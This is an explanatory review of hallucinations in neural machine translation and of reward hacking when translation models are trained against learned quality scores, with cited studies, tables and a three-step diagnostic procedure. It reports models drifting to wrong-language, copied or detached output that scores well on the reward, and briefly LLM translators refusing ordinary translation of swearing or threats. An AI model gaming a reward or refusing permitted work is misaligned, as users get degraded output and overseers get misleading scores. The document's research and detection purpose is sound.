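# Hallucinations in neural machine translation and the detection of reward exploitation

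## Translation models, quality scores and reward exploitation

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network that reads a source sentence and writes the translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. NMT systems handle common language pairs well, but they sometimes fail in ways that a human translator would not. They may repeat a phrase many times, copy the source, write in the wrong language, or produce a fluent sentence about something else. Researchers call some of these outputs hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the term broadly as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. In translation, the term usually refers only to output whose content is detached from the source. A wrong date or a garbled name does not count in this narrower sense, because the output is still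 an attempt to translate the passage.

The table below shows one bad translation of each kind. The first three come from a German-English model that Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) studied in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* without artificially altering its inputs. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recorded the other two for *Mending the Holes*, while training language models to translate with an automatic quality score as the reward.

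| Failure | Source sentence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory hallucination | German: where the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
| Strongly detached hallucination | German: bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm…", followed by a remark that the railway station is near |
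| Fully detached hallucination | German: move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply, marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Copying | English, for translation into Chinese: "USA Gymnastics and the USOC have the same goal…" | "USA Gymnastics and the USOC share the same goal…" |
| Off-target output | The same English sentence, again for translation into Chinese | A fluent Korean translation |

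Someone monitoring a model has to decide three things about an output like one of these. The first is whether it is a failure. The Korean sentence is a good translation for somebody who wanted Korean, and a repeated phrase is correct where the source repeats it. If the output is a failure, the second is whether the reward used in training encouraged it, since a bad reward and bad training data need different remedies. The third is which signal would have shown the problem without a bilingual reader checking every line.

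### What ordinary training optimises

An NMT model gives a probability to every possible target sentence, and it builds that probability out of many small predictions. For a source sentence $x$ and a target sentence $y$ of $N$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(y_n \mid x,\,y_{<n};\theta)$$

where $y_n$ is the $n$-th token, $y_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. If a three-token sentence has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.36. To translate, the system searches for a probable sentence or draws one at random, token after token.

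Ordinary training is maximum-likelihood training. The developer collects pairs of source sentences and human translations, $(x^{(s)}, y^{(s)})$, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the human translations as probable as possible. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\log P\left(y^{(s)}_n \mid x^{(s)},\,y^{(s)}_{<n};\theta\right)$$

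This formula contains no reward. The model does not generate translations of its own at this stage, so there are none to score. At each position, it receives the source and the human translator's words so far, and the update makes the translator's next word more likely. A model trained only this way can still hallucinate. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) reproduced both detached and oscillatory outputs by adding particular patterns of noise to the training corpus.

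Shen and colleagues cite two weaknesses of the likelihood objective from earlier work. First, the model continues a human translator's text during training, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. Second, the objective measures errors word by word, although users care about whole sentences. Both are reasons to let the model write complete translations during training and reward the good ones, which requires a way to score translations automatically.

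### Three kinds of quality score

The oldest kind of quality score counts matching words. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001, measures how many of an output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, a human translation of the same source. It lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The reference for the Stockholm sentence reads "Tickets for buses and the subway is too expensive, especially in Stockholm". "Bus and metro fares cost too much, above all in Stockholm" would be a good translation, but it shares only four of its eleven words and one of its ten word pairs with the reference. By these counts it does only slightly better than the hallucination about the hotel, which shares four of its fourteen words (BLEU counts "the" only once) and none of its word pairs.

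Learned scores are meant to compare meaning. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built BLEURT from BERT, a language model that already represents English text well. They trained it on about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered Wikipedia sentences, then on human ratings of outputs paired with reference translations. On the 2017 test set of the annual WMT translation evaluation, over seven language pairs into English, BLEURT's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.818, against 0.475 for sentence-level BLEU. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source text. A multilingual language model turns the source, output and reference translation into three vectors. In the version that predicts ratings directly, a small network takes the output and reference vectors, along with products and differences among the three, and is trained to minimise the squared error of its predictions.

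A learned score is thus a prediction of what a human rater would have said, and the raters mostly saw ordinary machine translations. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested the 2022 version of COMET on other kinds of output. For English to German, on a scale from 0 to 1, a real system averaged 0.837. A file of empty lines averaged 0.335, though a human rater following the guidelines would have given it zero. COMET also penalized output in the wrong language too little. Scoring a system's Ukrainian output as though it were the requested Russian lowered the average only from 0.853 to 0.797, well above the 0.463 for random but fluent Russian sentences. BLEU gives such cases much lower scores, because an empty line or a text in another script shares almost no words with the reference.

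Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation from the source and the output alone. COMET-Kiwi, for example, is a relative of COMET that omits the reference translation. This saves developers the cost of reference translations and lets them score translations of any text, including text in languages for which hardly any human translations exist. But the reference also showed which language the user wanted, and a QE model that receives only a source and an output lacks that information. Zouhar and colleagues therefore left COMET-Kiwi out of their language test. The last two rows of the table above show the consequence. Liu and colleagues scored both outputs with MetricX, a Google model that can work with or without a reference translation, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). The English paraphrase scored −3.08 and the Korean sentence −2.36.

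### Training against a score

Once there is a score, training can aim at it directly. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability $P(y \mid x;\theta)$ defined earlier, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward, which is the score of output $y$ for source $x$. (If the score needs a reference translation, the one belonging to $x$ goes in too.) The general objective is to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

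The first term is the average reward for the model's sampled translations of source sentences from a collection $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{start}}$, which is the model before training on the reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model puts probability on outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\beta = 0$ removes it.

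Shen and colleagues used the first term alone, under the name minimum risk training (MRT). They minimise an expected loss, which is the same objective with the sign reversed. Their toy example has three candidate translations with scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an average score of 0.50. Training shifts probability towards the best candidate, and when the probabilities reach 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.83. Real sentences have too many possible translations to list, so the method uses a sample, and they found that 100 per source sentence were enough. The method needs only each sample's score, so it works with any scoring metric, including BLEU.

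In the same example, suppose the second candidate, the worst of the three, is a copy of the source and receives a faulty score of 1.2 instead of 0.3. Training then moves probability towards the copy, just as it moved probability towards the good translation before, because the first term does not distinguish the two cases. The drift penalty may slow this movement, but it depends only on distance from the starting model, and a large enough gain in reward will outweigh it.

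According to *RIVAL* (2025), early work used BLEU as the reward, while more recent systems use learned scores, sometimes for individual tokens. QE rewards are also in current use. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) gives equal weight to COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE, a model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages. LaBSE is included to guard against fluent but unfaithful translations. Across 5,060 outputs in four languages, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.528, so each adds information that the other lacks.

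Developers tune chat models by the same formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, in which $x$ is a user's prompt, $y$ the response, and $r$ a learned reward. People see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, and training fits $r$ so that the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained to maximise the expected reward minus a drift penalty. According to the survey, without this penalty the model may move far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

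Outsiders can see the damage from reward exploitation more easily in translation than in chat. A reader of both languages can usually tell whether a translation matches its source sentence, but for many chat prompts there is no comparable standard for judging the response.

### What counts as reward exploitation

Reward exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, has two conditions. Training raises the reward, and the outputs become worse at the intended task. If $q(x,y)$ is the true quality of an output, both of these must hold:

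$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]>\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[r]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[q]<\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[q]$$

Reward exploitation, as described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), occurs when optimisation shifts probability to outputs that score well on the proxy but degrade the true objective. It doesn't require the model to intend to deceive. A related term, overoptimisation, refers to the stage of training at which the reward still rises while true quality falls.

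If quality and reward both fall, the training run has gone wrong for some reason other than reward exploitation. A single very bad output with a high score shows a fault in the score, but not that training exploited it, because the starting model may have produced such outputs just as often. Detecting exploitation therefore requires comparing the trained model with the starting model. In Liu and colleagues' translation experiments, 7.67% of outputs were in the wrong language before training and 92.43% were after training on a QE reward alone, so only the increase can be attributed to the reward.

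The second condition is harder to establish, since nobody observes $q$ directly. The best substitute is human judgement, followed by a score that played no part in training. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in which training an English-German model against BLEURT raised BLEURT by 14.96%, while BLEU fell by 100% and COMET turned negative. The study's result for COMET is milder and much less clear. Training against COMET raised it by 13.38% and lowered BLEU by 14.79%, but other learned scores rose too. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may have moved towards translations that keep the meaning of the reference in different words, which would lower BLEU but not a reader's opinion of the translation. However, agreement among learned scores is weak evidence of quality when they are built on the same language model. In these experiments,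 such scores, including COMET, tended to move together.

Reward exploitation cannot explain all translation hallucinations, because models trained without a reward produced them first. It is still unclear whether training with a reward makes these failures more frequent or causes new ones, and whether methods designed to detect the old failures still work when training has favoured the bad outputs. If they do, they may also be useful for chat models, which developers train by the same formula.

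Three figures describe how well a detector of translation failures works. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. All three can change between the starting model and the trained one, so a rise in flagged outputs is evidence against a reward only after someone has checked a sample of flagged and unflagged outputs from both models.

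## Types of translation failure and how ordinary training produces them

To show that a reward made a translation model worse, a developer has to count each kind of failure before and after training, using the same rules both times. The five tests below give every output one label. They run in order and stop at the first one that settles the label.

1. Is the output in the requested language? If it is, go to test 3.
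2. Does the output reproduce or reword the source in the source's own language? If so, it is copying. If not, it is off-target. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, show one of each from a model that should have translated French into German. It returned "Tout semble s'être bien passé" ("everything seems to have gone well") unchanged, and it turned "Mettez-le sur quatre assiettes" into the English "Put it on four plates."
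3. Does the output repeat a word or phrase that the source does not repeat? If so, it is an oscillatory hallucination. The German-English model of Guerreiro and colleagues wrote "Murnau was born in Murnau, Germany. He was born in Murnau, Germany." The source sentence was about the director Murnau's return to theatre rehearsals.
4. Does the content of the output come from the source? If none of it does, the output is fully detached. If only a topic or a few words do, it is strongly detached. Given a German phrase about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming, the same model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
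5. Anything left over is an attempt at translation, good or bad. Omissions and mistranslated names belong here, however serious they are.

The order of the tests matters. "Put it on four plates" is faithful to the French, so it would pass a test for detachment. The Murnau output is repetitive and also detached, because the source mentions no birthplace. Without a fixed order, two annotators could label it differently. Test 3 also requires checking the source, because repetition can be correct. In one of the training pairs that Raunak and colleagues examined, "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" is correctly translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

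Test 1 is least reliable on short outputs. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) point out in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* that language identification software does poorly on short sentences, and that many country names are spelled the same in two languages. An exact copy of a list of country names may therefore be a correct translation.

Omissions are easy to confuse with detachment when little of the source survives. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reviewed the hallucinations in the annotated corpus that Guerreiro and colleagues released. One was the output "Brussels" for a German fragment saying that something was recorded in Brussels in June. They object to calling this a hallucination because the output adds nothing to the source. By the tests above, it is an omission, since its only word comes from the source.

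Strong detachment is the hardest label to apply. For example, the corpus gives this label to a translation of the German sentence "Ich freue mich über jeden Tag, wo es mir so gut geht!" (roughly, "I am glad of every day on which I feel this well"). The model's output was "I look forward to seeing you every day!" But "every day" is in the source, and "ich freue mich" means "I look forward" when a different preposition follows it, so a reader could reasonably call the output a misread idiom with an invented ending.

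### Expert annotation of an ordinary model's output

Earlier researchers had mostly studied hallucinations they provoked themselves, by corrupting the training data or the input, or by testing models on unfamiliar kinds of text. Guerreiro and colleagues studied how a model fails without such provocation. They trained a model of about 77 million parameters on two thirds of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs from the 2018 WMT evaluation and held back the rest. An automatic filter removed doubtful pairs from the held-out set, leaving about 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate.

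The 1.3 million translations were too many to read, and a random sample would have contained almost no hallucinations. The researchers therefore used several candidate detectors to choose which translations people should read. For each detector, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and a random 250 from the worst 0.4%. Two professional translators, who had passed a test and attended three training sessions, labelled the resulting 3,415 translations.

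| Label | Translations | Share of the 3,415 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 60.0% |
| Translation error, not a hallucination | 1,073 | 31.4% |
| Fully detached hallucination | 118 | 3.5% |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 90 | 2.6% |
| Oscillatory hallucination | 86 | 2.5% |

The 294 hallucinations are 9% of the annotated set, but this is not the model's failure rate because the detectors selected the most suspicious outputs for annotation. The 294 cases are about 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, which gives a minimum rate. The true rate is higher by an unknown amount because the sample excluded hallucinations that every detector missed. The study did not separately label copying or off-target output, so its counts cover only tests 3 to 5.

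To measure how consistent the labels were, both translators annotated the same 400 outputs. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment and 0.42 for mistranslated names. A change in the number of strongly detached outputs between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless it is large or the same people labelled both sets.

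### Copied training pairs and copied output

Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the target sentences in the training data. If some of those are untranslated, the model learns to leave some sentences untranslated. Such pairs are common on the web, where a page may exist in two languages while its menus and copyright notices exist in only one. Khayrallah and Koehn read 200 German-English pairs from a raw web crawl and found only 23% acceptable. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, in 20% both were in the same language, and in another 4% the target was identical to the source.

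They then measured what each fault does to a model. To a clean German-English corpus they added faulty pairs of one kind at a time, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data. Mismatched sentences did little harm. Even at 100%, so that half of all pairs were wrong, BLEU fell only from 27.2 to 25.3. Untranslated German on the English side was far worse:

| Untranslated pairs added, relative to clean data | BLEU |
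|---|---|
| None | 27.2 |
| 5% | 17.6 |
| 10% | 11.2 |
| 20% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 3.2 |

When copies equal to 20% of the original training data were added, they made up one sixth of the training pairs, but 60% of the model's outputs were exact copies of the source. An older statistical system trained on the same data produced at most one exact copy.

The excess comes partly from how translation systems choose their output. Most use beam search, which keeps only the $k$ most probable partial translations at each position, so it tends to find the single most probable sentence. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, explains why that sentence can be a copy of the source. Suppose 1% of training pairs are copies, and a source sentence has 200 equally good translations. A model that learns these proportions exactly gives the copy a probability of 1% and each good translation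 $0.99/200$, or about 0.5%. Random sampling from this model returns the copy 1% of the time, but a perfect search returns it every time, because the good translations divide their probability among many versions and there is only one exact copy. The thesis cites a 2018 experiment in which making 1% of the training pairs copies lowered a model's score by 3.3 BLEU points with $k = 20$.

### Weak language signals and off-target output

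A multilingual model handles many language pairs with one set of parameters, and a short tag in the input names the language to write. Developers often train such a model only on pairs that include English, then ask it to translate between two other languages. This is zero-shot translation, and it is where off-target output is most frequent. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a model trained on English paired with five other languages wrote in the wrong language 1.9% of the time on the pairs it had seen and 32.1% of the time on those it had not. (Studies of zero-shot translation usually count copies as off-target, and these figures include them.)

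Wang and colleagues found two causes of off-target translation, one in the data and one in the model. In 5.8% of the training pairs, the target sentence was in the wrong language, usually the source language. The model also had one vocabulary for all languages, so nothing prevented it from writing an English word in a German sentence. When it translated from French to German, a pair it had never seen, it put about 39% of its probability on words outside the German vocabulary. Removing the faulty pairs before training cut the off-target rate from 32.1% to 10.0%, which shows that they were a cause. Blocking words from other languages during translation cut the rate to 12.7%, and both measures together cut it to 5.1%.

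However, deleting bad pairs does not give the model a stronger signal about which language to write. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, tested 90 zero-shot directions and found an average off-target rate of 29%, rising to 95% for Turkish to Gujarati. Of the wrong-language outputs, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the source. They also examined the encoder, which turns the input into vectors that the decoder uses to write the output. For French sentences tagged for different target languages, most of the encoder's vectors were mixed together, and many were mixed with those for English. The decoder had produced English far more often than any other language in training, so English was its most likely output when the signal was unclear.

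Shared words weaken the signal further. Chen and colleagues found that the off-target rate was higher for language pairs whose word frequencies diverge less (the average correlation between divergence and off-target rate was −0.77). When they gave each language its own output vocabulary, the average rate fell from 29% to 5%, although the model grew from 308 to 515 million parameters. When they also separated the input vocabularies, the rate rose to 84%. They suspect that the model then learned to infer the output language from the input language and ignored the tag.

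### Memorised pairs and noisy corpora

Detached and oscillatory outputs are harder to trace because they need not resemble any training pair. Raunak and colleagues tested two explanations, memorisation and noise in the training corpus.

A model has memorised a sentence pair if it translates the sentence well only when that pair was in its training data. To measure this, they trained ten models on different random subsets of a corpus of 160,000 German-English pairs. The memorisation value of pair $i$ is

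$$\text{mem}(i)=\mathbb{E}\left[M_i \mid i \text{ in the training set}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[M_i \mid i \text{ not in the training set}\right]$$

where $M_i$ scores how closely a model's output for source $i$ matches the human translation. They took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random others, and put a common word in front of each source sentence, trying 30 such words in turn. They counted a hallucination when an acceptable translation turned into one with almost nothing in common with it. This happened for 51 of the memorised sentences and for one of the random ones. The size of the gap depends on how $M$ measures the match. It was 51 to 1 with overlapping character sequences and 42 to 2 with BLEU, but only 8 to 4 when $M$ counted exact matches alone.

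Memorisation explains why a small change to the input can disrupt a translation, but models also hallucinate on unchanged input. To study those cases, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to the corpus, about 12% of the total, in one of four patterns, and had each model translate the same 21 German sentences. The last column gives each model's translation of one that means roughly "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future".

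| Wrong pairs added | Hallucinations among 21 outputs | Oscillatory | BLEU on a normal test set | Output for the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 33.65 | "this is an unpleasant situation that we 're trying to avoid in the future" |
| Many sources, each with a different unrelated target | 33% | 0% | 33.75 | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
| Many sources, sharing 21 unrelated targets | 43% | 5% | 33.26 | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
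| The 21 test sentences, each with 1,000 different targets | Not reported | 76% | 34.03 | "…been in the past two decades, but the world has been in the past." |
| The 21 test sentences, each with one wrong target, 1,000 times | Not reported | Not reported | 33.89 | "that is what she said." |

Each pattern caused a different failure. When many sources shared a few targets, the model learned to give those targets for sources it had never seen, and 38% of its outputs were exact copies of a training target. When one source had a thousand unrelated targets, the model had no consistent continuation to learn and looped through common phrases. When each source always had the same wrong target, the model memorised the wrong targets. BLEU on the normal test set hardly changed in any of these cases, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the failures.

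Two standard ways of making extra training data can multiply these failures. In distillation, a new model learns from an existing model's translations instead of human ones. The original corpus contained 41 hallucinations by an approximate automatic count, compared with 120 after a model without added noise retranslated it and 688 after the model with shared targets did. In back-translation, a model translates text from the target language to create artificial source sentences. Across a million sentences, the model with shared targets produced 7,280 suspected hallucinations, compared with 12 from the model that had learned fixed wrong answers. Because distillation can triple the hallucinations in a corpus without any reward, a developer looking for the effect of a reward needs the starting model itself as the baseline, not an earlier relative of it.

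Guerreiro and colleagues checked in their 2022 corpus whether detached outputs are training sentences retrieved at the wrong moment, as the shared-target pattern suggests, and found this only partly true. Of 44 distinct fully detached outputs, only 4 were exact copies of a training target. The others contained long stretches of text that appeared often in the training data, so the model seemed to be assembling frequent fragments. A model that has learned a stock sentence from many sources would also produce it for unrelated inputs. This could explain why "The staff were very friendly and helpful" occurs 104 times in the corpus as the output for unrelated sources, a repetition that made Vasileva and Sim think the data looked synthetic.

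Exact copies of training text do appear in the output of larger models. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, found that more than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. The same toxic sentences recurred for different sources and in different models, and the web data behind the training set contained exact matches. It is therefore worth searching the training data for a suspicious output, but the search should cover shared fragments as well as whole sentences.

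### Exposure bias

Besides faulty data, another cause is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In training, a model continues a human translator's words, but in use it continues its own. A model that has never had to recover from a mistake may rely too much on the words it has just written. If the first few are wrong, the rest of the sentence can be fluent and consistent with them but unrelated to the source.

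Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucinations. They trained German-English models on medical texts, then had them translate texts about computing and law, the Koran, and film subtitles, where hallucinations are frequent enough to count by hand. Two native German speakers rated each translation for fluency and accuracy. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

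The comparison was between ordinary training and the same models after further minimum risk training (MRT), in which a model learns from its own complete translations. For each source sentence $x$ the method drew a sample $S(x)$ of four translations and lowered

$$\sum_{y\in S(x)}\tilde{P}(y\mid x)\,\bigl(1-\text{BLEU}(y,y^{*})\bigr),\qquad \tilde{P}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S(x)}P(y'\mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

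where $y^{*}$ is the reference translation, $\tilde{P}$ is the model's probability rescaled to add up to one within the sample, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the rescaling favours the likelier candidates. Lowering this loss amounts to raising a BLEU reward. They ran the comparison with and without label smoothing, a common adjustment that stops a model from putting all its probability on one next word. The table shows the share of hallucinations in the unfamiliar fields for three beam sizes.

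| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then MRT | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then MRT | 24% | 26% | 32% |

With the usual beam of 4, MRT cut hallucinations from 35% to 29% without label smoothing and from 33% to 26% with it. The raters judged 500 translations per system at this setting, and both reductions were statistically significant. BLEU rose slightly in the unfamiliar fields, from 9.7 to 10.2 and from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical text, where the ordinary models hallucinated in only 1% to 2% of outputs, BLEU barely changed.

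Two examples illustrate these percentages. For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the ordinary model wrote "Do not pass it", and after MRT it wrote "We have found it." The second source is a Koranic verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, in German "Ableugner". The ordinary model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. After MRT it wrote "Do not apply to dleugner." This is still a bad translation, but its last word is a garbled form of "Ableugner", so by the tests at the start of this section the output changed from a hallucination to an ordinary error.

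Wang and Sennrich also looked for the mechanism by measuring the probability that each model gave, word by word, to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The ordinary model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally likely, so a sentence that had started wrongly incurred almost no further penalty. This explains why larger beams made matters worse, since they let more wrong beginnings survive the first few positions. MRT widened the gap in probability between the correct and the random sentence at later positions.

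The experiment does not completely isolate exposure bias. MRT trains the model on its own output, but it also replaces a word-by-word objective with one that scores the whole sentence, and either change could have helped. Most of the hallucinations also remained with MRT, so exposure bias is at best part of the explanation.

The result nevertheless shows that not all translation hallucinations are reward exploitation. About a third of the outputs were hallucinations before the models had received any reward, so the reward cannot have caused them. Once the models were trained with a reward, the reward rose and hallucinations fell, whereas in exploitation quality falls as the reward rises. If a model translates a verse about unbelievers as a warning about machines, BLEU gives the output a very low score because it shares hardly any words with the reference translation. A score that doesn't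 use a reference translation lacks this protection against rewarding hallucinations.

### How the failures changed with large language models

A 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues covered both multilingual NMT models, which are trained on pairs of translated sentences, and large language models (LLMs), which are trained mostly on ordinary text and then asked to translate. Its NMT models were the M2M-100 family, which handles 100 languages. When these models translated into English from languages with plenty of translated text, nearly all their hallucinations were oscillatory. Detached output was more common for languages with little translated text. The models also hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it, at rates of 4.1% and 2.3% for the middle-sized model.

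The LLM in the study was the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. Guerreiro and colleagues gave it English sentences slightly altered with misspellings, changed capitals or an extra word at the front, and looked for cases in which a good translation collapsed. None of ChatGPT's collapsed outputs was oscillatory. Many were in the wrong language or continued past the end of the translation, and some were statements that the task was impossible, such as "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers generated another output for the same input. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT on human feedback, so its failures, unlike those of the M2M-100 models, cannot be attributed to ordinary training alone.

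Translation companies now see the same kinds of output in their daily work. Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation-software provider Language Weaver, describe refusals ("I apologize, but I don't feel comfortable translating that particular phrase"), usually because of swearing, threats or copyright. Other outputs add a comment to a correct translation, such as "Translation into Italian:". The five tests fit these cases badly. An English refusal to translate into Russian would count as off-target, although the language is not the real problem. Vasileva and Sim class it as detached. Refusals and added comments need their own labels in any count of an LLM's failures.

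Smaller additions are harder to judge. One English sentence contained the phrase "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named the country as North Korea. Vasileva and Sim count this as a hallucination because the source sentence does not name the country. But when a model translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian as "Al's shop was around the corner", they counted the added word as good practice, since human translators also spell out what foreign readers would miss. Both translations are fluent and on topic, so telling the hallucination from the acceptable addition takes knowledge of the context and the audience.

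Published failure rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, an LLM specialised for translation, on half a million English news sentences per language, and counted outputs that an automatic score found unrelated to the source. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested small general-purpose LLMs and used another LLM as the judge, counting any unfaithful output, including text in an unexpected language, empty output and refusals. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) ran a trained detector over Sinhala-English translations from two families of NMT models, M2M-100 and the newer NLLB.

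| Translator | Languages | Share of outputs counted as failures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, largest model | To and from English, little training data | 11.2% | Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023 |
| M2M-100, largest model | To and from English, moderate training data | 0.03% | The same |
| M2M-100, largest model | To and from English, plentiful training data | None found | The same |
| ALMA-7B-R | English to German | 0.01% | Tang and colleagues |
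| ALMA-7B-R | English to Chinese | 0.46% | The same |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | English to Chinese | 19.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | English to Arabic | 42.5% | The same |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | English to Chinese | 12.5% | The same |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | English to Chinese | 10.0% | The same |
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | Sinhala to English | 3.4% flagged | *Fact over Fiction* |
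| M2M-100, smallest model | Sinhala to English | 17.0% flagged | The same |

The table shows how failure rates vary, but it doesn't show how often the best systems fail, because none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Native speakers checked the outputs that Tang and colleagues' score had flagged in a separate development set, and found serious errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones. This suggests that most flagged outputs are real failures, but the score may have missed others. The Sinhala figures are probably too high, because the detector also flags synonyms and words that English grammar requires. Counting only outputs that LaBSE also scores as poor matches for the source lowers the rates to 0.5% for NLLB and 4.2% for M2M-100.

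The gap between ALMA-7B-R and the smaller Gemma 2 model on English to Chinese, 0.46% against 19.2%, reflects differences in training as well as in definitions. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma model on 20,000 randomly chosen translation pairs, its rate fell to 3.6%. With 50,000 pairs, the Llama model's rate fell from 10.0% to 0.2%. These quick gains suggest that the models could already translate but often failed to start. Wu and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the Gemma model. Strengthening a single internal feature associated with beginning a translation cut its failures from 19.2% to 10.4% without further training. ALMA-7B-R had already been trained extensively on translation, including a stage that taught it to prefer the better of two translations, with COMET-family scores attached to the pairs. Its low rate therefore doesn't come from maximum-likelihood training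 alone.

For languages with very little text, detached output is still common even from LLMs. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, were full of hallucinations across models. For medical conversations, models often invented the output for the whole test set. Some outputs were unrelated to the source, some stayed on its topic but said something else, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. Religious themes were frequent, and some of the invented text was racist, sexist or violent, or spread misinformation.

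## When training against a learned quality score makes the failures worse

Three steps can show whether a reward caused a translation failure or made it more frequent.

1. Count the failure in the outputs of the starting model and the trained model, using the same source sentences and the same rules. If the rate has not risen, the training did not make it worse.
2. Use the training reward to score the failed outputs and correct translations of the same sentences. If the failed outputs score higher, the reward gave training an incentive to produce them.
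3. Change the reward so that the failure no longer scores well, train again from the same starting model with everything else unchanged, and count again. If the rate falls back, the incentive caused the rise.

The first two steps take little work but are inconclusive. A failure can become more frequent for other reasons, such as unsuitable training sentences, and a reward can overrate a bad output that the model never produces. The third step requires a second training run, but it is the only one that changes the suspected cause.

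Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give an example that passes all three. They trained small language models to produce readable translations, using the sum of BLEURT and an automatic readability score as the reward. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct translating from English into Chinese. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's translations with the starting model's, so 50% means no difference.

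| Model | Outputs not in Chinese | BLEURT | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Trained on BLEURT plus readability | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| The same, with a large penalty for text not in Chinese | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |

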